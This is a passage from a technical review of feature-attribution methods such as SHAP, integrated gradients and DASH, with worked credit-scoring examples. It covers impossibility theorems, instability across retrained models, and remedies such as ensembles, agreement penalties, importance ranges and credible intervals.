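Different purposes can call for different methods. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version, which fills in missing features from records that match the applicant on the rest, partly because it can expose hidden bias, such as a model using other features as a proxy for sex. They accept that another way of removing features may better show how the model calculates its prediction. No theorem in either framework ranks these purposes, so a lender that chooses a method also decides which question the applicant's explanation will answer.

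Different questions do not account for every conflict. Alice's SHAP runs all used the same method on the same model, and her reasons still changed with the sample. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that agreement between two methods does not establish that they are faithful to the model either. One reason, which the formula shows, is that methods with similar neighbourhoods can miss the same aspects of the model's behaviour.

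*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a single explanation reveals nothing about the decision function unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The defendant's zero for prior offences would be equally correct whether the score stayed flat down to one offence or dropped sharply at two. If the developer added that the score is the same for any number of offences from one upwards, the defendant would know that getting one offence struck from the record would not help, and that only a clean record might.

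## Theorems on what feature attributions cannot do

The defendant's attribution of zero was compatible with models that behave very differently on records close to the defendant's. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients have this problem at every record if the model could be any member of a rich enough class. That theorem is about a single fixed model, while a theorem from 2026 shows that no single ranking of features can suit several models at once.

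### Testing a claim about nearby records

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only an attribution can answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near one person's record. For example, an applicant might want to know whether paying off some debt would lower the risk score, or a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

They treat this as a hypothesis test. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ contain the models for which one answer is right, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the models for which the other is. The user sees the attribution $\phi(f)$ and applies a rule $h$, which gives the probability of choosing the second answer. The rule's performance is

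$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer for any model in $\mathcal{F}_0$, and sensitivity is the same for $\mathcal{F}_1$. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, while someone who always gives the second answer gets 0 and 1. Guesses of this kind always add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the attribution can do better:

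$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

It covers every method that has both the sum property and linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP, which fills in missing features from background rows, have both properties.

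The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the question is about. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the applicant with straight lines further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

### Four models with one debt

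Suppose an applicant has a debt of 4, the baseline is a debt of 1, and the applicant wants to know what would happen at debts between 3 and 5. Four possible models use only debt, and their scores follow straight lines between the points in the table.

| Model | Score at 1 | Score at 3 | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Attribution to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
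| C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

When a model uses only debt, the attribution to debt must equal the risk score at a debt of 4 minus the score at a debt of 1. This difference is 3 for models A, B and C, but repaying 1 unit of debt lowers the score under A, raises it under B and leaves it unchanged under C. Models A and D produce identical scores for debts between 3 and 5, yet the attribution to debt is 0 under D.

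The proof generalises this construction by keeping A's behaviour between 3 and 5 and giving the score any slope $s$ below 3. The baseline score is then $3 - 2s$ and the attribution is $1 + 2s$, so the slope $s = (\phi - 1)/2$ produces any desired attribution $\phi$. If the baseline is a set of people, the attribution is the applicant's score minus the set's average score, and changing a slope outside the range shifts that average in the same way.

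So for any two behaviours near the applicant, there are models $f_0$ and $f_1$ that show those behaviours and have the same attribution $\phi$. A rule that sees only $\phi$ must treat both models alike, which gives

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - h(\phi) \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

Han and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that an explanation will fail in *some* neighbourhood, possibly one no real person could occupy. Here the failure is in the neighbourhood the applicant asked about. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Model D shows why that inference is unsafe.

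"No better than guessing" describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong about half the time. If training only ever produced models like A, someone who read a positive attribution as "less debt would help" would always be right. The theorem shows that the attribution alone can't guarantee this, and that any success also depends on which models training tends to produce.

### How often the inference fails in practice

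Bilodeau and colleagues also tried to show that the inference fails on average. For the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they calculate that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. But they leave out the baseline's average value, so the result holds only if that average is zero. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.8, which their conditions allow, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

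Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked whether the attribution predicted how the network's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

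The rule they used for direction may partly explain the poor results. Under this rule, an attribution above some threshold means that raising the feature will raise the output, which can be wrong even for a linear model. In the earlier example, an applicant with four loans got an attribution of −2 against a baseline of five loans, although every extra loan raised the score. The sign depends on both the slope and which side of the baseline the applicant is on. Dividing the attribution by the applicant's signed distance from the baseline would correct this in a linear model. Integrated gradients did generally do better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which no applicant can be below. The theorem covers every possible rule, so it doesn't have this weakness.

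### Asking the model directly

One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to restrict the class of models. If the lender allows only linear models, the attribution and the baseline together reveal the slope of any feature on which the applicant differs from the baseline. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, limiting how steep the score can be is not enough, because their construction still works with gentle slopes.

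Another option is to use a method without the sum property, such as plain gradients. Gradients correctly show the effect of a small enough change, but how small the change must be depends on the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own advice is to define the question precisely and then query the model. For the four debt models, running the applicant's record at debts of 3 and 5 settles the matter. To check whether a feature has any effect within a range of width $\delta$, they propose trying $n$ random values. If the score can change by at most $L$ per unit, a departure of size $\epsilon$ must spread over a stretch about $2\epsilon/L$ wide (half that at the edge of the range). The chance of finding it is therefore about

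$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and a feature with no effect never triggers a false alarm. With $L = \delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, 20 queries find the effect about 88% of the time, and 50 queries over 99% of the time.

The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity. That many queries is practical for a lender or hospital that runs the model, but an applicant usually can't query it at all.

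Srinivas and Fleuret proved in 2019 that a method with the sum property can't depend only on the model's weights when the model consists of linear pieces. For example, the score $2x_1 + 3x_2$ has the same weights for everyone, but one applicant scores 14 and another scores 0, so one set of attributions can't add up to both scores. Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that methods whose attributions vary continuously can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the right advice changes suddenly.

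### One ranking for two models

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads), moves from a single model to what happens when a lender retrains it. Its survey of earlier theorems mentions Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), who showed that SHAP can rank features wrongly when every input is either true or false. The survey also wrongly says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sum property and linearity cannot coexist, though SHAP has both.

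Caraker and colleagues consider three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution to $j$ is larger.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is a *full ranking* if it puts every pair of features in order. (The paper calls this "completeness", which is Bilodeau and colleagues' word for the sum property.)

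The theorem assumes only that, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model gives $j$ the larger attribution and another gives $k$ the larger one. A ranking then can't be full, stable and faithful at once. For the lender with two records of the same debt, a full ranking has to put one of them first. If it puts the stated debt first, a stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including the model $x_2$, which uses only the credit bureau's figure, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. If it puts the bureau's figure first, the ranking isn't faithful to the model $x_1$.

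The paper summarises this as "pick two", but its definitions don't quite support that. A ranking faithful to both models would have to put each feature above the other, which is impossible, so giving up the full ranking doesn't help. Ties solve the problem only if "faithful" means the ranking never *reverses* a model's order. The paper relies on this weaker meaning when it recommends averaging attributions over many retrained models and reporting near-equal features as tied.

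### When two models will disagree

Caraker and colleagues use a swap to show that such pairs of models exist. If two features are interchangeable in the data and a model relies more on the first, exchanging their roles gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. In this symmetric case, a retrained model is equally likely to rely more on either feature.

Correlation alone doesn't make features interchangeable. The paper claims the result for any correlation above zero, but its proof assumes this symmetry. In the paper's Lending Club loan records, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. In its opening example, income and debt-to-income ratio swap ranks in roughly half of all retrained models, but in its simulation of such data, with a correlation of 0.99, the order changed only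 8% of the time.

Caraker and colleagues list three ways to avoid the problem: uncorrelated features, a training procedure that always produces the same model, and an algorithm with a built-in preference for one feature. Uncorrelated features only partly avoid it, because two independent features of equal importance can still swap ranks through small training errors. A fixed procedure works as long as nothing else changes. With random sampling switched off, XGBoost, a common program for boosted trees, gave identical rankings for all 50 seeds, but new data could still produce a different model.

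### The ratio for boosted trees

The paper also estimates how unequal the attributions to two correlated features become. Each split in a boosted tree uses whichever feature most reduces the remaining error. If the first tree uses the stated debt, and its correlation with the bureau's figure is $\rho$, only a share $1-\rho^2$ of the second feature's variance is still new information. Later trees therefore use it less. For $T$ trees, Caraker and colleagues assume the split counts

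$$n_{\text{first}} = \frac{T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad n_{\text{other}} = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}.$$

They also assume that a feature's attribution is proportional to its split count. The ratio of the larger count to the smaller is $1/(1-\rho^2)$. With 100 trees and $\rho = 0.9$, the counts are 84 and 16, and the ratio is 5.3.

The paper offers informal arguments for these assumptions, but the split counts it measured in real trees don't match them well:

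| Ratio of split counts | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one level of splits | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Three levels | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Six levels | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Ten levels | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

A corrected formula, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha$ about 0.6, fits the one-level trees much better, because a single split captures only part of what a feature could contribute. Caraker and colleagues call the original formula an order-of-magnitude prediction. Its value is almost eight times too high for three-level trees at a correlation of 0.95.

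The ratio depends on the kind of model. Lasso regression sets many coefficients to exactly zero. In the paper's account, it keeps one feature of a correlated group and drops the rest, so the ratio is infinite. In a random forest, the trees don't build on one another, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step from premises to conclusion. The central theorem's only premise is that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, so the result is beyond reasonable doubt, though the proof was short enough to check by hand.

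The premises for the ratio include assumed split counts and attributions proportional to them. The computer confirms that these premises imply a ratio of 10.26 at a correlation of 0.95, whether or not real trees satisfy them. The whole project contains 305 theorems and 16 axioms, or statements accepted without proof. Caraker and colleagues constructed a small artificial case in which the 14 axioms about models and attributions all hold, which shows that these axioms are consistent but not that they describe real software. The work in Lean also exposed two inconsistencies in an earlier version of the axioms.

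### The survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of its models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

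In the survey, one pair of unimportant features near the bottom of the list is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, and datasets with more features have more pairs that could do so. The paper's introduction therefore wrongly presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the *most important* feature changes.

Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models can miss some instability. They give the survey's power to detect it as about 60% in one place and 32% in another. But the true share could also be lower than 68%, because chance can push a stable pair to the threshold of three disagreeing models out of 20. A pair whose true rate of disagreement is 5% has about a 7.5% chance of reaching three. Among ten independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one reaches three is about 54%.

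Neural networks may be less stable than boosted trees. On a breast cancer dataset, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across retrained networks, compared with 37% across boosted trees. The figure for trees fell to 23% when every seed used the same test records instead of different ones. Repeating the SHAP calculation on one fixed network left only 11% of pairs unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks. *Signal or noise?* reports similar variation in networks that classify heart traces. All of them performed well, but attribution maps from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52.

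### From global rankings to one refusal

The attributions in the survey are global, meaning each is the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many records. The central theorem doesn't require global attributions. For the applicant at (2, 2), the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ give opposite rankings of the applicant's reasons, so no single ranking can match both.

Caraker and colleagues tested single decisions in a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and 25 boosted-tree models. Five of the features were correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus. Among 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for 43.2% depended on the model. That figure seems to include anyone for whom even one of the 25 models gave a different reason. If so, two randomly chosen models would disagree less often.

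The paper also argues that if global rankings are unstable, rankings for individuals must be at least as unstable on average. This doesn't follow. A counterexample has four applicants with the values (4, 3), (3, 4), (8, 7) and (7, 8), whose two features have a correlation of 0.88. The two models are $0.51x_1 + 0.49x_2$ and $0.49x_1 + 0.51x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0). The global attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about 2.81 and 2.70 under the first model and the reverse under the second, so the global ranking changes. But the applicant at (4, 3) gets (2.04, 1.47) from the first model and (1.96, 1.53) from the second, so $x_1$ ranks first both times. The other three applicants' rankings don't change either.

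The paper's argument assumes that averaging over people reduces the variation between models but leaves the gap between two features unchanged. Here averaging removes most of the gap, because $x_1$ matters more for half the applicants and $x_2$ for the other half. An unstable global ranking therefore doesn't prove that a particular applicant's reasons are unstable, and a lender has to check that applicant's own attributions.

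### Models that nobody deployed

The main reply to Caraker and colleagues is that a refused applicant is asking about the deployed model, and an explanation of that model doesn't have to agree with explanations of undeployed models. If the lender uses $x_1$, the stated debt is the main reason for the refusal, even though another training run might have produced $x_2$.

Caraker and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish explaining what one model learned from explaining what models of that kind tend to learn, and they say that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. They recommend that someone debugging a deployed model use that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability.

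The reply also weakens their claim that using SHAP to audit a model for proxy discrimination is a coin toss when features are collinear. Auditors who examine two different training runs may reach opposite conclusions because the two models rely on the proxy to different degrees. If both audit the deployed model with the same method and baseline, they should agree, apart from sampling error.

But the reply doesn't answer Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which is about the deployed model alone. If that model could be either A or B, the applicant wouldn't know whether repaying some of the debt would help, even if the lender reproduced the attribution of 3 exactly every time.

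## Ensemble, consensus and interval explanations

When equally accurate models lead to conflicting explanations, a lender can average their attributions, report a range, or keep only the statements that hold for every model. It can also train its models differently so that fewer conflicts arise. These remedies can make explanations more stable, but the resulting explanation may no longer describe the model that made the decision.

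### Abstaining when the vote is close

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proposed an ensemble of models that makes a prediction only when enough of its members agree. The lender trains $n$ models that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed. For each applicant, it counts the votes for the two most popular predictions and runs a binomial test, which gives the chance that tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the votes. If that chance is at most $\alpha$ (5% in the main experiments), the ensemble returns the most popular prediction. Otherwise it abstains.

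Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so an ensemble of five abstains on everyone, even when its members are unanimous. Larger ensembles can tolerate some dissent:

| Models | Smallest majority that passes | Abstentions, German Credit | Abstentions, Taiwanese Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 16.5% | 2.3% |

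Black and colleagues prove that, for any applicant, the ensemble contradicts the answer most models from the same training procedure would give with probability at most $\alpha$. If ensembles abstain on an average share $\beta$ of people, two of them produce different outputs for at most a share $2(\alpha+\beta)$ of people, counting an abstention as an output. This bound is about 15% for ensembles of 20 models on the Taiwanese data.

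The experimental results were better than this bound. When Black and colleagues compared 24 single networks with different starting weights, at least two networks gave different predictions for 57% of the people in German Credit and 8.2% in Taiwanese Credit. No two selective ensembles gave opposite predictions for anyone. That count appears to ignore cases where one ensemble predicts and another abstains, since it was also zero for the ensembles of five.

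The drawback is that the ensemble sometimes abstains. On German Credit, counting each abstention as an error lowers a 20-model ensemble's accuracy from 74.7% to 66.4%. In practice, the lender's staff would have to decide roughly one in six applications.

Abstaining by itself does little to reduce explanation multiplicity. In the earlier example of two identical debt records, all three models refuse the applicant at (2, 2), so an ensemble of enough such models would not abstain, and the explanations for the refusal would still conflict.

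### The same decisions with unrelated gradients

Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can agree on the label of every record and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt is above 1, on a scale from 0 to 10. A classifier could score a debt of $x$ as $-5 - 0.1x$ if it is at most 1 and as $5 - 0.1x$ if it is larger, and refuse applicants with positive scores. It would make the same decisions as the lender, but its gradient would be −0.1, as if more debt made an applicant safer.

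The general proof does the same with any bounded, continuous function that has a gradient almost everywhere. It adds a constant to the function where the label is "refuse" and subtracts one where the label is "accept". These shifts don't change the gradients, so the gradients need to change only in an arbitrarily narrow strip along the decision boundary.

The theorem requires only the labels to match. A model trained to predict the probability of default also has to fit how often people default at each level of debt, and the odd score above would do that badly. The theorem therefore shows what differences in gradients are possible, but experiments are needed to measure how large they are in practice.

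The explanations differed a great deal on German Credit. Two networks with different starting weights shared 27% of their top five features for the same person, or just over one feature. Explanations of two different people by the same network shared 20%. Removing a single record from the training data reduced the overlap to 49%. On Taiwanese Credit, networks with different starting weights shared 76%, compared with 55% for different people.

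Averaging the members' gradients roughly doubled agreement on the main measures. This is what one would expect if each network's attributions were a shared pattern plus independent noise. A correlation of $r$ between two single networks would then become

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

between two averages of $n$ networks. For German Credit, where $r$ was 0.28, averages of 15 networks would have a correlation of about 0.85. Abstaining improved agreement further, mainly on datasets with many abstentions. The theorem that bounds disagreement between ensembles covers only their predictions, however, so it gives no guarantee about the explanations.

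### DASH

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) comes from Caraker and colleagues, who proved that no single full ranking of features can match models that order them differently. In the simplest form of DASH, the lender leaves its deployed model unchanged, trains about 25 models with different seeds, averages their SHAP values, and reports features as tied when their averages are too close to rank.

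To decide whether two features are tied, DASH calculates the difference $D$ between their attributions in each of $M$ models. With $\bar{D}$ as the average difference and $s$ as its standard deviation across models, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}.$$

A value below 1.96 means a tie.

The test is essential because averaging alone doesn't produce ties. If two features matter equally on average, the gap between their estimated averages shrinks as $M$ grows, but chance still determines which one ranks higher.

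But two features can tie even when one matters more. For the least stable pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues estimate a true gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. A typical $Z$ would be 0.75 with 25 models and 2.1 with 200, so they would usually be tied in the smaller ensemble and often ranked in the larger one. A lender that reports a tie should therefore also report how many models it trained.

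The same reasoning gives the number of models needed to rank two features correctly 95% of the time. The average gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, so a true gap of $\Delta$ must be at least 1.645 times as large. This gives

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

or about 120 models for the breast cancer pair.

According to the preprint's summary, 25 models reduce the rate of reversals below 1%, but the rate in its comparison on artificial data was 3–4%, down from 16–19% for single models. For the breast cancer pair, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so every ensemble of that size probably contained the same models.

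A similar doubt applies to the earlier simulation of loan refusals. Caraker and colleagues report that DASH gave everyone a stable main reason, with income features tied in 12.3% of cases. If DASH averaged all 25 models in the simulation, it produced only one set of averages. Comparing that set with averages from a second batch of 25 models would have tested whether the reasons were stable.

### What the larger DASH procedure adds

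*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) tests a more elaborate version. The method trains 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings and gives each tree only 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group. It discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 of the rest that differ most in how they use the features, and averages their SHAP values. It also reports how much each feature's attribution varies between models, relative to its average size.

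The table shows the average rank correlation between feature rankings from repeated runs. "Reseeded average" is an average over 30 models with the same settings but different seeds.

| Data | Best single model | Reseeded average | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Artificial, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
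| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Plain reseeding achieved most of the improvement, and on the superconductor data an average of the most accurate models did better than DASH (0.976). On nonlinear data with a correlation of 0.5, DASH hardly improved on a single model (0.857 against 0.850). A DASH run took about 140 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the standard procedure of trying 30 models and explaining the best.

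A single very large model, with about 15,000 trees, had the least stable rankings of all, at 0.938 on the linear data. Caraker and colleagues attribute this to boosted trees continuing to favor whichever near-duplicate feature they use first. That can't be the whole explanation, because the large model was also the least stable when the features were uncorrelated. It was also less accurate, so it may not belong among the equally good models.

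All these rankings are global, but an applicant needs signed attributions for one decision. DASH's larger procedure averages signed values, while its simple recipe averages absolute values over many people. If a feature adds 1 point to an applicant's score in one model and subtracts 1 in another, the signed average is 0, which hides the feature's influence. The absolute average is 1, which shows the influence but hides that the effect has opposite signs in the two models.

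### Training a model until the methods agree

Averaging over models doesn't resolve conflicts between SHAP, LIME and gradients on the same model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, address these by adding a penalty for disagreement to the training loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\bigl[\,1 - \mu\, s(E_1,E_2) - (1-\mu)\, p(E_1,E_2)\bigr].$$

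Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two methods' attributions for the same prediction, $s$ is their rank correlation, and $p$ is the ordinary correlation between their values. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the penalty between the two correlations. (The paper's printed formula adds the correlations, which would reward disagreement, so the signs here follow its description instead.)

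The loss needs both correlations because either one alone can miss a conflict. For example, the attributions (10, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (10, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have an ordinary correlation of almost 1 but a rank correlation of only 0.2.

The researchers trained for agreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients, because ordinary training requires explanation methods that can be differentiated. On the California housing data, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that weren't in the loss, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On a dataset about electricity prices, the penalty for disagreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The penalised networks remained more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets.

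Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. They value it as a sanity check, because the choice of method matters less when the methods agree. But methods can agree completely and still mislead an applicant. Suppose the lender's risk score is

$$f = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 2(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

where $x_1$ is the stated debt and $x_2$ is the credit bureau's figure. The applicant at (2, 2) scores 3. The last term has no slope wherever the two debts are equal, so plain gradients give (1, 0.5). Integrated gradients and SHAP, from a baseline of (0, 0), both give (2, 1). All three methods rank the stated debt first and suggest that it raises the score.

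If the applicant then corrects the stated debt from 2 to 1, the score rises to 4, because the model penalises the mismatch. The disagreement penalty couldn't have prevented this, because the debts are equal in all the lender's records, and the two methods in the loss always agree on such records.

Each method still calculates its attributions correctly on the retrained model. Schwarzschild and colleagues expected the penalty to push networks towards linear behaviour, which would make gradients better at predicting the effect of larger changes. A lender can test those predictions by changing one feature at a time and recording the score. Agreement between the methods can't replace this test, because training rewarded the model for producing it. Another training run could still produce a model that relies on the other debt record.

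### The range of a feature's importance

Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting a range over the whole Rashomon set. They start from *model reliance*, which measures how much one model needs a feature. The analyst shuffles the feature's values among people and divides the loss after shuffling by the loss before. A result of 1 means that the model doesn't need the feature, and 1.18 means that shuffling raises the loss by 18%. *Model class reliance* is the lowest and highest reliance among the good models:

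$$\Bigl[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \text{MR}_j(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \text{MR}_j(f)\Bigr].$$

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, calculated model reliance for credit models from a competition run by the scoring company FICO. These four had accuracies between 72% and 74%:

| Model | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit burden |
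|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The revolving credit burden is the most important of these features in logistic regression but useless in the additive model. Its range across the four models is 1.00 to 1.23, and the range across all good models would be at least as wide.

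The lender's duplicate debt records show how to read such a range. Let both records equal $x$, with variance 1, and let the outcome be $x$ plus noise of variance 1. Every model $\theta x_1 + (1-\theta)x_2$ then has a squared error of 1. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to $1 + 2\theta^2$. If $\theta$ can take any value from 0 to 1, reliance on the stated debt ranges from 1 to 3, and so does reliance on the bureau's figure. Shuffling both records together raises the error to 3 in every model.

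So the lender needs at least one of the two records, and either is enough. It could report "debt" as one reason with a stable importance, instead of dividing that importance arbitrarily between the two records. Caraker and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the total attribution of a correlated group.

A lower limit above 1 means that every good model in the class relies on the feature, and an upper limit of 1 means that none does. These facts are useful to an auditor but less so to an applicant, because a feature can matter to most good models and still be irrelevant to the deployed one.

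### One applicant under three models

For individual decisions, *Partial Order in Chaos* keeps only the statements on which all the good models agree. Suppose three equally accurate models each give an applicant a score 10 points above the baseline, with these attributions:

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
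| Stated debt | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Bureau debt | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 0 to 3 |
| Recent applications | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −1 to 2 |

All three models rank missed payments first and the bureau's debt figure above recent applications. They disagree about stated debt, which models A and C rank second and model B ranks last. Keeping only the shared rankings gives a partial order, which settles four of the six pairs of features and leaves two open. The models also agree that missed payments and stated debt raise the score, but they disagree on whether recent applications raise or lower it.

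The ranges for missed payments and stated debt overlap between 4 and 5, so a reader couldn't tell from the ranges alone that missed payments come first in every model. The partial order shows this because it compares the features within each model before comparing across models.

DASH's test gives a similar result, although it needs more than three models to be reliable. It ties the stated debt with both the bureau debt ($Z = 0.66$) and recent applications ($Z = 1.3$), but ranks the bureau debt above recent applications ($Z = 4.0$). An ordinary ranking with ties cannot show this, because two features tied with a third must also be tied with each other.

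Even a statement that all the models agree on depends on how the lender defines its features. The two debt records together contribute 5, 4 and 5 points in the three models. If they are counted as one feature, debt is as important as missed payments in models B and C, so it is no longer true that missed payments are the main reason in every model.

A majority vote would rank more pairs of features than a unanimity rule, but it can produce a cycle. If three models rank features as a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, a majority puts a above b, b above c, and c above a. Unanimity can't produce a cycle, because if every model puts a above b and b above c, every model also puts a above c. A majority can also rank features that are equally important. In the earlier experiment with five networks and two features of equal importance, four networks ranked $x_2$ first, so a majority vote would have wrongly put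 it above the other feature, while a unanimity rule would have correctly left the pair unranked.

### Checking every good model

Unanimity depends on which models the lender trains. If 1% of good models reverse the order of a pair of features, a random sample of 25 has a 78% chance of missing them all, but a sample of 200 has only a 13% chance. A small sample therefore tends to keep too many statements.

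For some classes of model, the lender can check every good model. Rudin and colleagues describe algorithms that can find, often in minutes, all the accurate models among small decision trees, sparse additive models, and scoring systems with whole-number points. A program can then test each statement on every one of these models.

Linear models with squared loss need only algebra. In the earlier ridge example without a penalty, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best coefficients $\theta^*$. For any fixed weights $a$, the combination $a^\top\theta$ stays within

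$$a^\top\theta^* \pm \sqrt{\epsilon\, a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a}.$$

For an applicant two units above average on each of two features with unit variance and correlation $\rho$, setting $a = (2, -2)$ gives the difference between the two attributions. This difference can move by up to $\sqrt{8\epsilon/(1-\rho)}$ in either direction. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.28 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.89 if their correlation is 0.9. The lender can state that the first feature matters more only if its attribution in the best model exceeds the second's by more than this limit.

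Setting $a = (2, 2)$ gives the sum of the two attributions, which can move by only $\sqrt{8\epsilon/(1+\rho)}$. This limit falls from 0.28 to 0.21 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The total becomes more certain even as the division between the features becomes less so, which is another reason to report correlated features as a group.

### Credible intervals for one model

Some intervals instead measure the uncertainty that comes from sampling. LIME and Kernel SHAP calculate attributions from a sample of altered records, so the attributions are only estimates. In *Reliable Post Hoc Explanations* (2021), Slack and colleagues developed Bayesian versions of both methods. A Bayesian regression starts with a probability distribution for each coefficient and updates it with the scores of the altered records. This gives a credible interval, which contains the coefficient with a stated probability,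 such as 95%, if the regression's assumptions hold.

A lender can use the interval to judge whether it has sampled enough. The interval narrows by roughly half each time the number of altered records quadruples, but it covers only the sampling error for one model. In the three-model example, the stated debt might have an interval of 4.6 to 5.4 under model A and 0.6 to 1.4 under model B. More altered records would shrink both intervals but leave the four-point gap between their midpoints.

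An experiment by Caraker and colleagues shows the same limit. On artificial data, two procedures designed to reduce SHAP's sampling error left 16–19% of feature rankings reversed between retrained models, no better than ordinary SHAP. A third procedure, which did not rank features whose confidence intervals overlapped, reduced reversals to 0.2–3.1% but ranked only about 55% of the pairs.

### An average that describes no model

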